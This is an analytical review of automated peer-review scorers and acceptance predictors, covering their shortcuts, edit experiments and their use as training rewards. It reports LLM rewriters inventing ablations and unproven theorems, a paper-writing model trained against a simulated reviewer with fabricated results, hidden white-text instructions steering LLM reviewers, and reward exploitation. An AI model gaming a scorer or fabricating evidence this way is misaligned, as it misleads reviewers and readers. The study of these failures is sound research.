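Konan and colleagues also added countable features, such as page count, number of references and density of cross-references, to the neural models' input and retrained them. The text model gained 0.6 points on 2025 papers and 0.7 on 2026 papers, while the image model lost 0.4 and 1.5. With roughly 680 test papers from 2025 and 990 from 2026, changes this small could easily be noise. They suggest that the model already picks up these signals from the paper itself. If so, the result supports the idea that the neural models use countable features, because adding information a model already has would not improve its predictions.

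A more direct test would pair accepted and rejected papers of the same length and with similar counts, and measure how often the model picks the accepted one. Konan and colleagues did not run this test. Their closest evidence is the high accuracy on AAAI papers, which length cannot explain but a leak might.

### Shrinking and reordering the pages

Konan and colleagues also trained a model on much smaller images. They tiled ten pages into a single picture of 2,380 by 1,512 pixels, which left about 360,000 pixels per page, compared with up to a million in the normal input. To check how much text was still legible, they asked the original Qwen model to transcribe both versions. It recovered about 80% of the text word for word from the normal screenshots and about 30% from the tiled picture. The predictor's accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%, and its AUC from 0.736 to 0.704.

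They take this as support for Huang's idea that a paper's overall appearance predicts acceptance, but concede that they cannot separate appearance from the text that remains readable. That concession matters a lot because thirty percent of a ten-page paper is still about three pages of text, and titles, headings and large table entries are probably the easiest parts to read. The picture also shows how many figures and tables the paper has and how full the pages are, so a model that relied on countable features would lose little. Replacing every word with random letters while keeping the layout would isolate appearance, but nobody has reported that experiment for PaperScorer.

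The text model, however, has no access to figures or page layout, and at 66.0% it is as accurate as the model given the tiled picture. Appearance therefore cannot be necessary for most of the accuracy. The cues that matter seem to be available in both text and images, as length and the amount of experimental material are.

The image model outperforms the text model by 2.3 points on ICLR and 3.3 on arXiv. Konan and colleagues found both differences statistically significant and attribute them to figures, layout and visual polish. They describe the image model's input as screenshots alone, but the model card on their research group's Hugging Face account, zlab-princeton, also lists the paper's text, so it is unclear whether the model also received text.

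Changing the order of the material matters even less. Reversing the pages lowered the image model's score by about one point, as noted in the audits of the datasets, and reversing the sections lowered the text model's score by 1.3 points (67.0% to 65.7%). Konan and colleagues conclude that the models do not depend on cues at the start of a paper. The result also shows that the models make little use of how an argument develops from one section to the next. It doesn't show that they ignore the content, since a human reader could also learn a lot from sections in the wrong order. But reversal leaves almost every countable feature unchanged, so a model that relied on those features would score nearly as well on reversed papers.

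Larger models do not predict better either. On ICLR, versions with three billion and 14 billion parameters scored within about two points of the seven-billion versions, with no consistent trend. Larger models would probably do better if the task required a deep understanding of the research. But noisy labels could also hide such a gain, so the result at most suggests that the task does not require it.

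Konan and colleagues also examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to a computation inside the network. When the model produces its answer, 37% of the attention in the last layer goes to the discussion and conclusion, 28% to the experiments, 15% to the methods and less than 10% each to the introduction and the background. This pattern would fit a model that relies on results, but it could also reflect position, since the conclusion comes last and is closest to the answer. Konan and colleagues caution that attention does not establish what causes a prediction.

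### Predictions from the title and abstract

A predictor can do fairly well with much less than 30% of the text. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained a model that receives only the title and abstract. An existing language model for scientific text, which they left unchanged, turns these into 768 numbers, and a small network converts the numbers into a score. The network learns from pairs of papers to give the higher score to the paper with the higher average review score.

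They compared this model with two LLM reviewers. The first, from earlier work on AI-generated research ideas, takes two papers and predicts which will get the higher score. On 200 papers from each of two conferences, the small model was right more often:

| Test papers | Small model, title and abstract | LLM reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 58.5% | 55.2% |

The second was the reviewer from *The AI Scientist*. Its scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the average human score on the ICLR papers, compared with 0.33 for the small model. As a human benchmark, Hoepner and colleagues correlated the score of one randomly chosen reviewer per paper with the average of the others and got 0.41. With only 200 papers, the difference between 0.33 and 0.16 is a little under two standard errors.

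The small model may also have benefited from GitHub links. In the public ICLR 2024 files, accepted papers have these links in their abstracts far more often than rejected ones. If Hoepner and colleagues took their abstracts from the same files, a link could have raised a paper's score. The effect is probably small, because the model did equally well on NeurIPS, which publishes reviews almost only for accepted papers.

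An abstract contains no evidence that the results are correct, so the small model must be using the topic, the claims or the style. Hoepner and colleagues separated some of these by asking GPT-3.5 to extract each paper's research hypothesis (the problem and the proposed solution) and training a model on that alone. It picked the higher-scored ICLR paper 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for titles and abstracts on the same test set. The models that used abstracts also gave high weight to phrases about results, such as a speedup over leading systems, which an author can write whether or not the results are real.

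The model's accuracy also depends on the venue. When Hoepner and colleagues trained it on all the venues on OpenReview together, it was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They suggest this is because conferences have different standards and cover different topics. A measure of research quality should not depend so heavily on which conference the papers come from.

Both LLM reviewers came from work published in 2024, and current ones are better. The general models in Konan and colleagues' tests have correlations of up to 0.44 with ICLR ratings. King and Worthington (*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, 2026) found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a model can write good reviews and still give unreliable verdicts. Hamroun (*Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, 2026) asked four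 current models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. A model trained on a conference's decisions at least learns that conference's threshold for acceptance.

### Moving between ICLR and arXiv

PaperScorer has a similar problem to Hoepner and colleagues' model on papers from another source. The table gives the shares of accepted and rejected papers that each image model labels correctly.

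| Trained on | Tested on | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | ICLR | 69.2% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 0.736 |
| ICLR | arXiv | 50.1% | 78.2% | 64.2% | 0.719 |
| arXiv | arXiv | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 0.843 |
| arXiv | ICLR | 52.5% | 68.9% | 60.7% | 0.653 |

On the other collection, each model still identifies most of the rejected papers but misses about half of the accepted ones. Konan and colleagues conclude that the models predict rejection for unfamiliar papers. To correct this, they chose a new cut-off using a small labelled sample from the new source. The models then identified over 88% of accepted papers but under 40% of rejected ones, and accuracy did not improve. The researchers infer that the models also rank the papers poorly, so the cut-off is not the only problem.

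The AUC figures suggest that this is true mainly of the arXiv-trained model, whose AUC drops from 0.843 on arXiv papers to 0.653 on ICLR papers. The ICLR-trained model ranks arXiv papers almost as well as ICLR papers (0.719 and 0.736), so it seems to have learned cues that also work elsewhere, but not the additional ones that make arXiv papers so predictable for a model trained on them. Those additional cues are of little use for judging an ICLR submission, whether they reflect real differences between conferences or artefacts of the collection, so the 77.5% figure is not a better measure of the model's skill than the 68.3%.

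### Do the scores track quality?

The best evidence that PaperScorer has learned something about quality is that its score agrees with measures it wasn't trained on. It was trained only on accept and reject decisions, but on ICLR papers its score has a correlation of 0.48 with the average reviewer rating, higher than any of the baselines. Hoepner and colleagues found that, over all ICLR papers in their data, a single reviewer has a correlation of 0.50 with the average of the others. The years and measures differ, but PaperScorer seems to agree with reviewers about as well as one reviewer agrees with the rest.

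Later citations are a more independent check because reviewers don't control them. For 678 papers from ICLR 2025, citations had a correlation of about 0.25 with the model's score and 0.26 with the human review scores. Konan and colleagues call the result encouraging but preliminary because it covers one conference and one year.

These results make it unlikely that the model has learned only accidents of the dataset, but a model relying on proxies for quality would produce the same pattern. If better papers tend to be longer and have more experiments, a score based on length and number of experiments will correlate with reviewers' ratings, and probably with citations too. Such features may also influence ratings directly, and Jung and colleagues found slightly higher contribution scores for papers with more tables. The results don't include the correlation of the simple regression's score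 with the same ratings and citations. If that correlation were weaker than the neural model's in the same proportion as the regression's link with decisions, it would be about 0.3 for ratings. The neural model would then have a real advantage, but a good part of its agreement with ratings would be possible without judging the research.

Citations are also a flawed measure of paper quality. Acceptance at ICLR makes a paper more visible, so any model that predicts acceptance will predict citations to some extent, even if the committee chose badly. Hoepner and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying only accepted papers, and found correlations between review scores and citations of 0.12 to 0.19 at ICLR and about 0.1 at NeurIPS. Popular topics also attract more citations, and a model can easily recognise a topic.

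Although the model's predictions and the review scores correlate about equally with future citations (0.25 and 0.26), the predictions contain some information about citations that the scores lack. If the predictions were linked to citations only through what they share with the review scores, we would expect a correlation of about 0.48 × 0.26, or 0.12, which is half the actual figure. The additional information could be about quality that is hard to see in a few noisy reviews, or about how fashionable the topic is. The three correlations fit both explanations.

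Konan and colleagues do not claim that the score measures novelty or long-term impact, and there are some checks PaperScorer cannot make, whatever its training data. It can detect that a paper reports an ablation, compares its method with five others and claims a three-point gain. It cannot run the code, ask the authors a question, check a proof in an appendix that the data cleaning removed, or search for a nearly identical paper from the month before. Human reviewers often skip these checks too, but they can make them when something looks wrong. If one team ran its experiments and another invented the same numbers and wrote the same manuscript, PaperScorer would give both papers the same score.

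## Experiments that edit the paper and keep the results

A model that scores papers from the manuscript alone may give the same results different scores when they are written up differently. Researchers can test for this by scoring a paper before and after an edit that leaves the findings unchanged. Both versions have the same subject, authors and experiments, so any change in the score is a response to presentation.

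The test works only if the edit leaves the paper's content unchanged, and a language model told to improve a paper may also add claims or results. Researchers also need to know how much the score changes for reasons other than the improvement. A prompted LLM reviewer often gives the same file different scores on different runs. A trained predictor such as PaperScorer gives one file one score, but almost any rewording will shift that score a little. Researchers can measure this background variation with a neutral paraphrase, which rewords the text without trying to improve it.

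A score that barely changes after an edit may still depend on features that the edit left alone, such as the number of tables, so the small change does not prove that the score is based on the research.

### Editing PaperScorer's papers one section at a time

Konan and colleagues ran such a test on the text version of PaperScorer. They chose 30 papers that ICLR 2026 had accepted despite low presentation scores, and that the model scored between 0.45 and 0.50, just under its cut-off for acceptance. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, then edited each paper's introduction, background, methods, experiments and discussion separately, leaving the other four unchanged each time. Its instructions allowed changes to the framing, order, explanations and technical detail, but not to numerical results. Each section went through up to four rounds of editing, for about 600 edits in all.

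For each section, they recorded the largest change in the acceptance score across the four rounds. They also sorted the edits into five types, using the summary that Codex wrote for each edit, and compared how well each type worked.

| Section edited | Largest gain in score (points) | Edits that helped | Edits that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3.9 to 4.2 | clarifying terms (+11%), toning down claims (+5%) | restructuring the narrative (−13%) |
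| Background | 3.9 to 4.2 | citing evidence (+8%), restructuring the narrative (+8%) | clarifying terms (−12%) |
| Methods | 4.7 | formalising notation and definitions (+14%) | every other type |
| Experiments | 5.4 to 6.1 | restructuring the narrative (+12%) | – |
| Discussion | 5.4 to 6.1 | restructuring the narrative (+24%) | citing evidence (−29%) |

Konan and colleagues describe the percentages as success rates. The percentages cannot be average changes in the score, since even the best edits to the discussion raised the score by only about six points.

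The gains are small, but they can change the model's prediction for these papers. A paper that rises from 0.47 to 0.52 crosses the cut-off and moves from "reject" to "accept", although its results are the same.

The published figures probably overstate the effect of a typical edit, because they come from the best of four versions. If editing did nothing useful and each version's score varied randomly around the original with a standard deviation of five points, the best of four would still score about five points higher on average, which is roughly the gain in the table.

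Chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though, because Konan and colleagues report that most of it came from the first edit, which involves no choice among versions. If so, the first edit raised the score by at least two or three points on average. They do not give the exact figure, which would be the most useful one in the experiment.

The result of the first edit is also unaffected by a contradiction in their description. In one passage, Codex receives PaperScorer's score after every round. In another, each round starts with a fresh agent that has not seen the scores, and scoring happens only after all the editing is done. If Codex saw the scores, the later rounds measure how well an agent can search for wording that raises them; otherwise, they measure ordinary editing. In either case, Codex made the first edit without seeing a score.

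The choice of papers creates another problem. The text model scores most accepted papers above 0.5, so it underrated these 30, perhaps partly because of accidents of wording. Rewriting a section replaces some of those accidents with new ones, so the score would tend to drift up towards the usual level for accepted papers even if the writing got no better. Konan and colleagues do not report a neutral paraphrase, which would measure this drift, and they edited no rejected papers. Applying the same edits to rejected papers that score just above 0.5 would be a good check, because drift would lower their scores.

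The results by type of edit are weaker still. Each section received about 120 edits, an average of about 24 for each of the five types. A success rate based on so few edits has a standard error of about 10 points, and somewhat more when several of the edits come from the same paper. With 25 combinations of section and type, a few would look impressive by luck. Konan and colleagues note that the pattern matches common advice on writing papers and infer that the model has learned how a paper should be structured, but the pattern is too noisy to support that inference.

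Adding evidence to the discussion almost certainly made it longer, yet this was the most harmful type of edit. A predictor that mainly rewarded length would have raised the score. But Konan and colleagues do not report how the edits changed length or any other countable feature, so we cannot tell from the experiment which properties of the new text changed the score.

They also found that later rounds did not keep raising the score, and that style edits did not push papers above 0.7, where the model is most reliable. They suggest that the model limits how much style alone can raise a paper's score. But four rounds of editing, possibly without feedback, are too few to show that this limit would hold against a system that optimizes the score through training or search.

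### Rewriting a paper for a prompted reviewer

Most edit experiments use prompted LLM reviewers, which respond to style based on their general training and the instructions in the prompt. These reviewers and trained predictors may each have weaknesses that the other lacks.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how much a single automatic rewrite raises a paper's score. They took 60 random ICLR 2026 papers and did the following with each:

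1. An LLM reviewer wrote a review of the paper and rated it from 1 to 10.
2. Another model received the paper's LaTeX source together with the review. Its instructions were to fix every weakness and aim for a 10, while keeping all figures and tables and staying within about 5% of the original length.
3. The LLM reviewer rated the new version.

The experiment used four versions of the rewriting prompt, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations. The rewrite raised the rating by 0.45 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

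The average gain is real but modest. On the scale in the reviewer's prompt, two points separate "marginally below" the acceptance threshold from "marginally above" it. Baumann and colleagues report no second rating of the unedited papers, but random variation would raise and lower ratings about equally, so it cannot explain an average gain on papers chosen at random. The 24 combinations are not independent tests, because they all use the same 60 papers and three of the four prompts are close paraphrases. The remaining prompt also asks for wording that subtly steers an automated reviewer.

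Baumann and colleagues describe their procedure, "paper laundering", as cosmetic, but some rewrites changed the findings. They inspected five papers whose ratings had risen by at least one point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained an ablation study with invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem without a proof. The prompt encourages such additions because it includes instructions to add missing comparisons and deepen the experimental analysis. These five papers don't show how much of the 0.45-point gain came from style and how much from fabrication.

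They also counted words across all 60 papers to show that the changes were mainly stylistic. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It added 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The net increase is about 34 words in a paper of several thousand. The counts show that the style changed but don't link that change to the ratings. It would have been more informative to compare rating gains between papers whose rewrites added many such words and papers whose rewrites added few.

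The GPT reviewers gave larger increases than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own writing. But both rewriting models were GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may give larger increases whichever model does the rewriting. Adding Claude as a rewriter would separate the two explanations.

The rewriting model also saw the review, an advantage that authors would not have with a real reviewer. This advantage may be small, because LLM reviewers tend to raise the same points. In the same study, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrase in a sample of human or AI-assisted reviews appeared in 0.5%. An author who gets a practice review from one model can therefore guess much of the criticism in a review from another.

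Hidden instructions, such as white text telling a reviewer to be positive, are a different problem because they are meant to override the reviewer's task. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *MMReview* that such instructions raised the average scores that most models gave.

### Ten rounds of cosmetic edits

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tried to keep the edits cosmetic and measured how much scores change without any edit. It used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences. About a third of the papers had been rejected. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, reviewed the latest version of each paper and made one edit in response. The overall score runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

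They ran three versions of the editing prompt. The strictest allowed only superficial changes. The default version neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes; it was based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt but left out the instructions that invite new content. An adversarial version allowed anything that might help, including invented evidence. For comparison, they had the model score the unedited papers ten times.

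| Treatment | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Default prompt | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Invented evidence allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

Scores rose for 36% of the papers after cosmetic editing and for 27% with no editing. The edits caused about 90 more papers' scores to rise and about 60 fewer to fall. The effect was a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. It was larger for rejected papers, with scores rising for 42% and falling for 19%.

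Hatzel and colleagues ran the reviewer model three times on each paper with the prompt they used in the editing loop, and the three scores were not all the same for 79% of the papers. Any study that counts improved papers without rescoring the originals will therefore count some of this noise as improvement.

The default prompt had almost no effect, and the result did not reach Hatzel and colleagues' threshold for significance. The experiments differ in too many ways to say whether this is a failure to reproduce Baumann and colleagues' finding. Baumann and colleagues used a finer rating scale and stronger models, which rewrote the whole paper at once. Hatzel and colleagues made one edit per round and had removed the instructions that produced new content. If fabricated or substantive additions caused much of the gain in the earlier study, removing those instructions would shrink it.

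The results from the adversarial prompt, however, suggest the opposite. The model used its freedom almost entirely to describe experiments that nobody had run, and this helped less than rewording did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing stronger evidence. A scorer that based its scores mainly on research content should have responded strongly to extra experiments if it treated them as real, so this reviewer either did not treat them as real or gave them little weight.

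The "cosmetic" edits may also not have been purely cosmetic. A second call to the model checked that each edit was of a permitted type and that the text it replaced matched the paper, but not that the new text kept the original meaning. The permitted types include reorganising a paper and adding or changing references, which can be real improvements. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, so the study does not show whether the gains would carry over to a different reviewer. Baumann and colleagues found gains across model families, though with more permissive edits.

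### Papers that a language model wrote or polished

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared different papers before editing any. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had language models write papers from the same keywords. The models predicted the experimental results without running any experiments. A simulated committee, run on the language model DeepSeek-R1, then reviewed all the papers.

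| | Human-written | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 to 10) | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Reached the acceptance score of 6 | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score in a pair on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

Papers with made-up results beat papers with real ones. This is a reason to be wary of the reviewer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing style, because the ideas and claimed results also differed, and a language model can invent arbitrarily impressive results.

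Li and colleagues asked people which paper was better in each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. The human-written paper won 56.7% of the judgements and the language model's paper won 33.3%. These percentages fit two judgements per pair, which would mean 17 against 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, people did not share the reviewer's strong preference for the language model's paper in these pairs. The disagreement is probably smaller over all 100 pairs, because the reviewer was most likely to be wrong where the gaps were largest.

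Their polishing experiment comes closer to holding the research fixed. A language model reworded human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. Scores rose as it polished more of the text, from 5.69 at the start to 5.94 at 40%.

The starting score of 5.69 is well below the 5.94 that human papers averaged in the first round. If Li and colleagues chose these papers for their low scores, some of the rise would have happened on a second scoring without any polishing. Scores rose steadily with the amount of polishing, though, which suggests that the wording also had an effect. Selection for low scores is a stronger concern in another of their results, in which rejected human papers went from 5.66 to 6.02 after one revision, since those papers were in the sample only because they had scored badly.

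The polished papers became more like the machine-written ones in most of the measured features. Machine-written papers had a higher share of distinct words (0.43 against 0.26), though part of that difference is due to length, because common words repeat more in longer texts. They were also shorter, with shorter sentences and paragraphs, so these reviewers were not simply rewarding long papers. Length may well be a cue for predictors trained on conference decisions but not for prompted reviewers.

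Li and colleagues also found that human-written papers got lower scores when their abstracts had more words about risk, bias or limitations. Machine-written papers on such subjects kept a positive tone and did not get lower scores. Li and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers dislike critical statements, but the correlation could also reflect the kind of research that uses such words. An edit experiment could test their conclusion directly by giving the same abstract a more negative or more positive framing.

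### Do clearer papers deserve higher scores?

A rewritten paper may deserve its higher score, because reviewers judge the paper as well as the research, and readers can check a clear argument more easily than a muddled one. Baumann and colleagues instructed their LLM reviewer to consider clarity, among other criteria, and to reward authors for being open about limitations. A rewrite that explains the method better and adds hedges fits those instructions.

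Baumann and colleagues accept that language models can make a manuscript more readable, but argue that the rewrites involve no human oversight or new experiments and target the reviewer's preferences. They also found that rewriting made papers more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where identical texts score 1. These are good reasons not to let such a reviewer make decisions, but they do not rule out that the rewrites made the papers clearer.

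Some evidence suggests that automatic revision does improve papers. Li and colleagues had people check whether revised versions of 22 machine-written papers addressed the reviewer's complaints. The checkers found an improvement on 81 (47%) of the 174 complaints that rewording could address. Hatzel and colleagues found larger gains for rejected papers, as one would expect if those papers were less well written to begin with. Human readers respond to clarity too, as the economists in Feld and colleagues' experiment did.

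Rewriting a paper without changing its experiments or results may rightly raise its score if the score is a forecast of committee decisions. A score that measures the research should stay the same, unless the original was so unclear that the score was based on a misreading of the findings, which the clearer explanation corrects.

Separate scores for soundness and presentation would make it easier to judge whether a scorer is responding to a cosmetic edit appropriately. ICLR's review form has asked for both, along with marks for contribution and an overall rating. A cosmetic edit can reasonably raise the presentation mark, but if it also raises the soundness mark, the scorer is treating good writing as good evidence. Hatzel and colleagues' reviewer gave a soundness score, but they analysed only the overall score.

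### What a human re-review would show

Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review the original and edited versions of many papers. Each version would need different reviewers, assigned at random, because someone who saw both would notice the edit. Feld and colleagues ran their experiment this way, but with human editors and no automated scorer.

If human scores stay flat while the automated score rises, the edit has exploited a shortcut that only the scorer uses. If both rise by similar amounts, the scorer is reproducing a human response, which could mean that the paper is better or that the humans are biased too. Asking the reviewers to state the main result and its weakest point would help distinguish these cases, because an edit that improves a paper should help people understand it, while one that only makes it sound impressive should not. For a trained predictor like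 PaperScorer, the same study would show whether edits that raise its score would also raise a paper's chances with a real committee.

The study would have to be fairly large because human reviewers disagree so much. Baumann and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers of the same ICLR paper. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between one reviewer's score for the original and another's score for the edited version would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The study would then need about 250 papers with one review of each version, or about 85 with three, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.45 points. With 60 papers and one review of each version, it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 points or more.

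## What happens when a predictor is used as a reward

An acceptance predictor's published accuracy is measured on papers whose authors never saw its score. These authors wrote for human reviewers, and their papers were long or full of tables for ordinary reasons, such as having many experiments to report. Length was correlated with acceptance partly because nobody was trying to exploit the correlation.

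Using the score as a reward changes which papers people and systems write. A system may produce many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model to write papers that score higher. The new papers then contain whatever raises the score, so the predictor's accuracy on the old papers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

### Two illustrations

Konan and colleagues found a weight of +0.47 for length at ICLR, so one more standard deviation of length raises a paper's predicted chance of acceptance from 50% to about 61.5%. Two standard deviations raise it to 72% and three to 80%. These predictions are about right on average for papers that are long because there was more to report. If the three standard deviations are filler, the 80% prediction is wrong unless committees reward filler. These figures are only an illustration, since adding text would also change other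 features in the regression.

A second illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much of the benefit goes to quality. Suppose a predictor's score is

r = 0.4*q* + 0.5*s* + noise

where *q* is the quality of the research and *s* is a shortcut such as length. Both are in standard deviations from the average, *q*, *s* and the noise are independent, and the noise is just large enough to give r a standard deviation of 1. A system writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

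1. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft has a score of about 1.77.
2. The expected quality of a draft with score r is 0.4r, so the winner's quality is about 0.7 standard deviations above average.
3. The expected value of the shortcut is 0.5r, or about 0.9 standard deviations above average.

Quality accounts for only 16% of the gain in score, the shortcut for 25%, and noise for the rest. Selecting on such a weak score can still be worthwhile, because the selected draft is better, and choosing from 100 drafts would raise quality by one standard deviation.

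This calculation assumes that the 16 drafts differ in quality as much as papers by different teams do. Drafts by one system about the same experiments will differ much less in quality, though they may differ just as much in length and style. If quality varies a fifth as much and everything else stays the same, picking the highest-scoring of the 16 drafts raises *q* by 0.03 and *s* by 0.96.

The result is worse if the writer can raise *s* directly. Adding three standard deviations of filler raises the score by 1.5, which puts an average paper above 93% of unpadded ones. Getting the same increase through better research would take an improvement of 3.75 standard deviations. If half of authors pad this way, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and about 96% of the top-scoring tenth of papers are padded. The average quality of that top tenth falls from 0.70 to 0.59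 standard deviations above the mean. The loss is moderate because this example assumes that good and bad researchers are equally likely to pad, and it would be larger if authors with weak results padded more.

Training a writer on the score adds more pressure, because each round starts from the writer the previous round produced. The formula sets no limit on *s*, so training keeps increasing it until something else stops it, such as a page limit or a predictor that no longer rewards extra length.

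### How each kind of shortcut fails

A predictor that relies on a dataset leak fails immediately as a reward. If accepted papers in the training data more often contain LaTeX commands or an acknowledgements section, a writing model that optimises the score learns to include them. Reviewers did not respond to these traces, so the score rises but human opinion of the paper does not. The failure is therefore fairly easy to detect by having people rate the drafts.

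Quality proxies fail more gradually. In the arXiv regression, papers that mentioned an ablation were accepted more often. A writer could respond by running an ablation, which would improve the paper, or by just adding the word or making up a table. A system that only produces text can't run the experiment, so in its papers the proxy stops tracking quality at once.

If a shortcut feature also sways reviewers, people who rate the optimised papers will agree with the predictor, and the experiment will look like a success. Detecting the problem takes evidence from outside the manuscript, such as a rerun of the code or an attempt to replicate the result.

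### A simulated reviewer as the reward

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write machine learning papers using scores from a second model that simulates peer review. They fine-tuned the reviewer, a language model with 123 billion parameters, on 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024 and their reviews. The reviewer writes several reviews of a paper, starting with the most critical, and the reward is the average of their ratings, which run from 1 to 10.

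The writer first learned from about 12,700 accepted papers to produce a paper from a list of references and their abstracts. The reward training then repeated these steps:

1. The writer produced three drafts for each of a set of reference lists, which came from 4,152 recent arXiv papers.
2. The reviewer scored the drafts. The highest-scoring draft became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
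3. Training raised the probability of the preferred draft relative to the rejected one.

The writer invented all of its experimental results to save time, so the reward could depend on the ideas, the writing and the invented numbers, but not on whether the ideas worked.

Reward training slightly raised the average simulated score, from 5.12 to 5.36. Keeping the best of 100 papers raised it much further, to 7.02. Three language-processing researchers with reviewing experience then each rated ten of the selected papers.

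| Papers | Simulated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 (ICLR 2024) |
| Other human-written papers | 5.24 (arXiv preprints) | 5.5 (all ICLR 2024 submissions) |
| Writer's papers, no selection | 5.36 | – |
| Writer's papers, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

The simulated reviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted ones, while people scored them 1.6 points below. The gap is approximate, because the two columns use different sets of human-written papers, and the human scores for those papers came from ICLR's own reviewers. Part of the 7.02 is also luck, because the highest of 100 noisy scores overstates the quality of the paper that received it. But these details alone can't explain a gap of almost three points.

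The experiment does not show whether selection improved the papers, because Weng and colleagues report no human ratings of unselected drafts. The selected papers scored higher than those from *The AI Scientist*, which the same researchers rated 3.6, but a different system wrote those.

The reward did not penalise the writer's papers for their results, all of which were fictional. The reviewer gave these papers 2.71 for soundness on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave real preprints 2.70. The human experts gave the selected papers 2.6, so they may not have been able to tell either. A reward based only on the manuscript cannot penalise well-made fictional results.

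The reviewer may also have learned a leak. The reviewer predicted ICLR 2024 decisions with 74.2% accuracy on 782 test papers. On the same test, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 53.1% and an F1 of 34.7, averaged over the two classes. A model would get those results by giving every paper the same verdict, so the test set must be nearly balanced. The reviewer's accuracy can therefore be compared with PaperScorer's on cleaned ICLR papers, which was about six points lower even though PaperScorer trained on about five times as many papers. Weng and colleagues used LaTeX files when arXiv had them and converted PDFs otherwise, the same mixture of formats that caused a leak in the DeepReview data. The writer's drafts are in LaTeX, so such a leak would raise all their scores without changing which draft wins.

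Weng and colleagues' main experiments do not test which features of a draft raised its score. Their training method divides the log-probability of each draft by its length, but this only affects how the writer learns from a preferred draft. If the reviewer gives long papers higher scores, long papers still become the preferred examples. The reviewer can detect gross failures. When Weng and colleagues removed a term that keeps the writer close to its training examples, the writer began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and its average score fell to 4.91.

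A reviewer used as a reward is more likely to miss subtler errors. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a reviewer to check a paper's claims against evidence elsewhere in the manuscript, and part of the reward was for matching human scores. On papers with deliberately inserted logical errors, its reviews identified 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. A writer trained against such a reviewer would not be penalized for almost three quarters of these errors.

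Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, rewarded models for scoring scientific text correctly. They saw early signs that the models were exploiting the reward by writing only about the scoring criteria, so they penalised very short and very long outputs.

### Learning to predict citations

Other researchers replace acceptance with citations, which come from the whole field instead of a few reviewers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers from the same subfield and a similar date. In each pair, one paper has at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. A language model receives the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. Reinforcement learning rewards it for correct predictions.

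The most accurate of these judges, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The model gets credit for a pair only if it picks the better-cited paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The test pairs are easier than the training pairs because the better-cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

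The study checks for several shortcuts. Reversing the order of the papers removes any benefit from always preferring the first one. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and were posted in the same quarter. Another 245 pairs match papers on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these sets, so the judge is not simply recognising famous people or popular subjects. None of the matched sets controls for the length or wording of the abstract.

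The researchers then used a smaller judge, with four billion parameters, to reward a model that proposes ideas. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, the model writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

In a majority vote, three strong language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. When the researchers instead used a judge with no training on citations as the reward, the figure was 73.0%. A tie would be 50%, so about three quarters of the gain came from optimising against a general language model's judgments.

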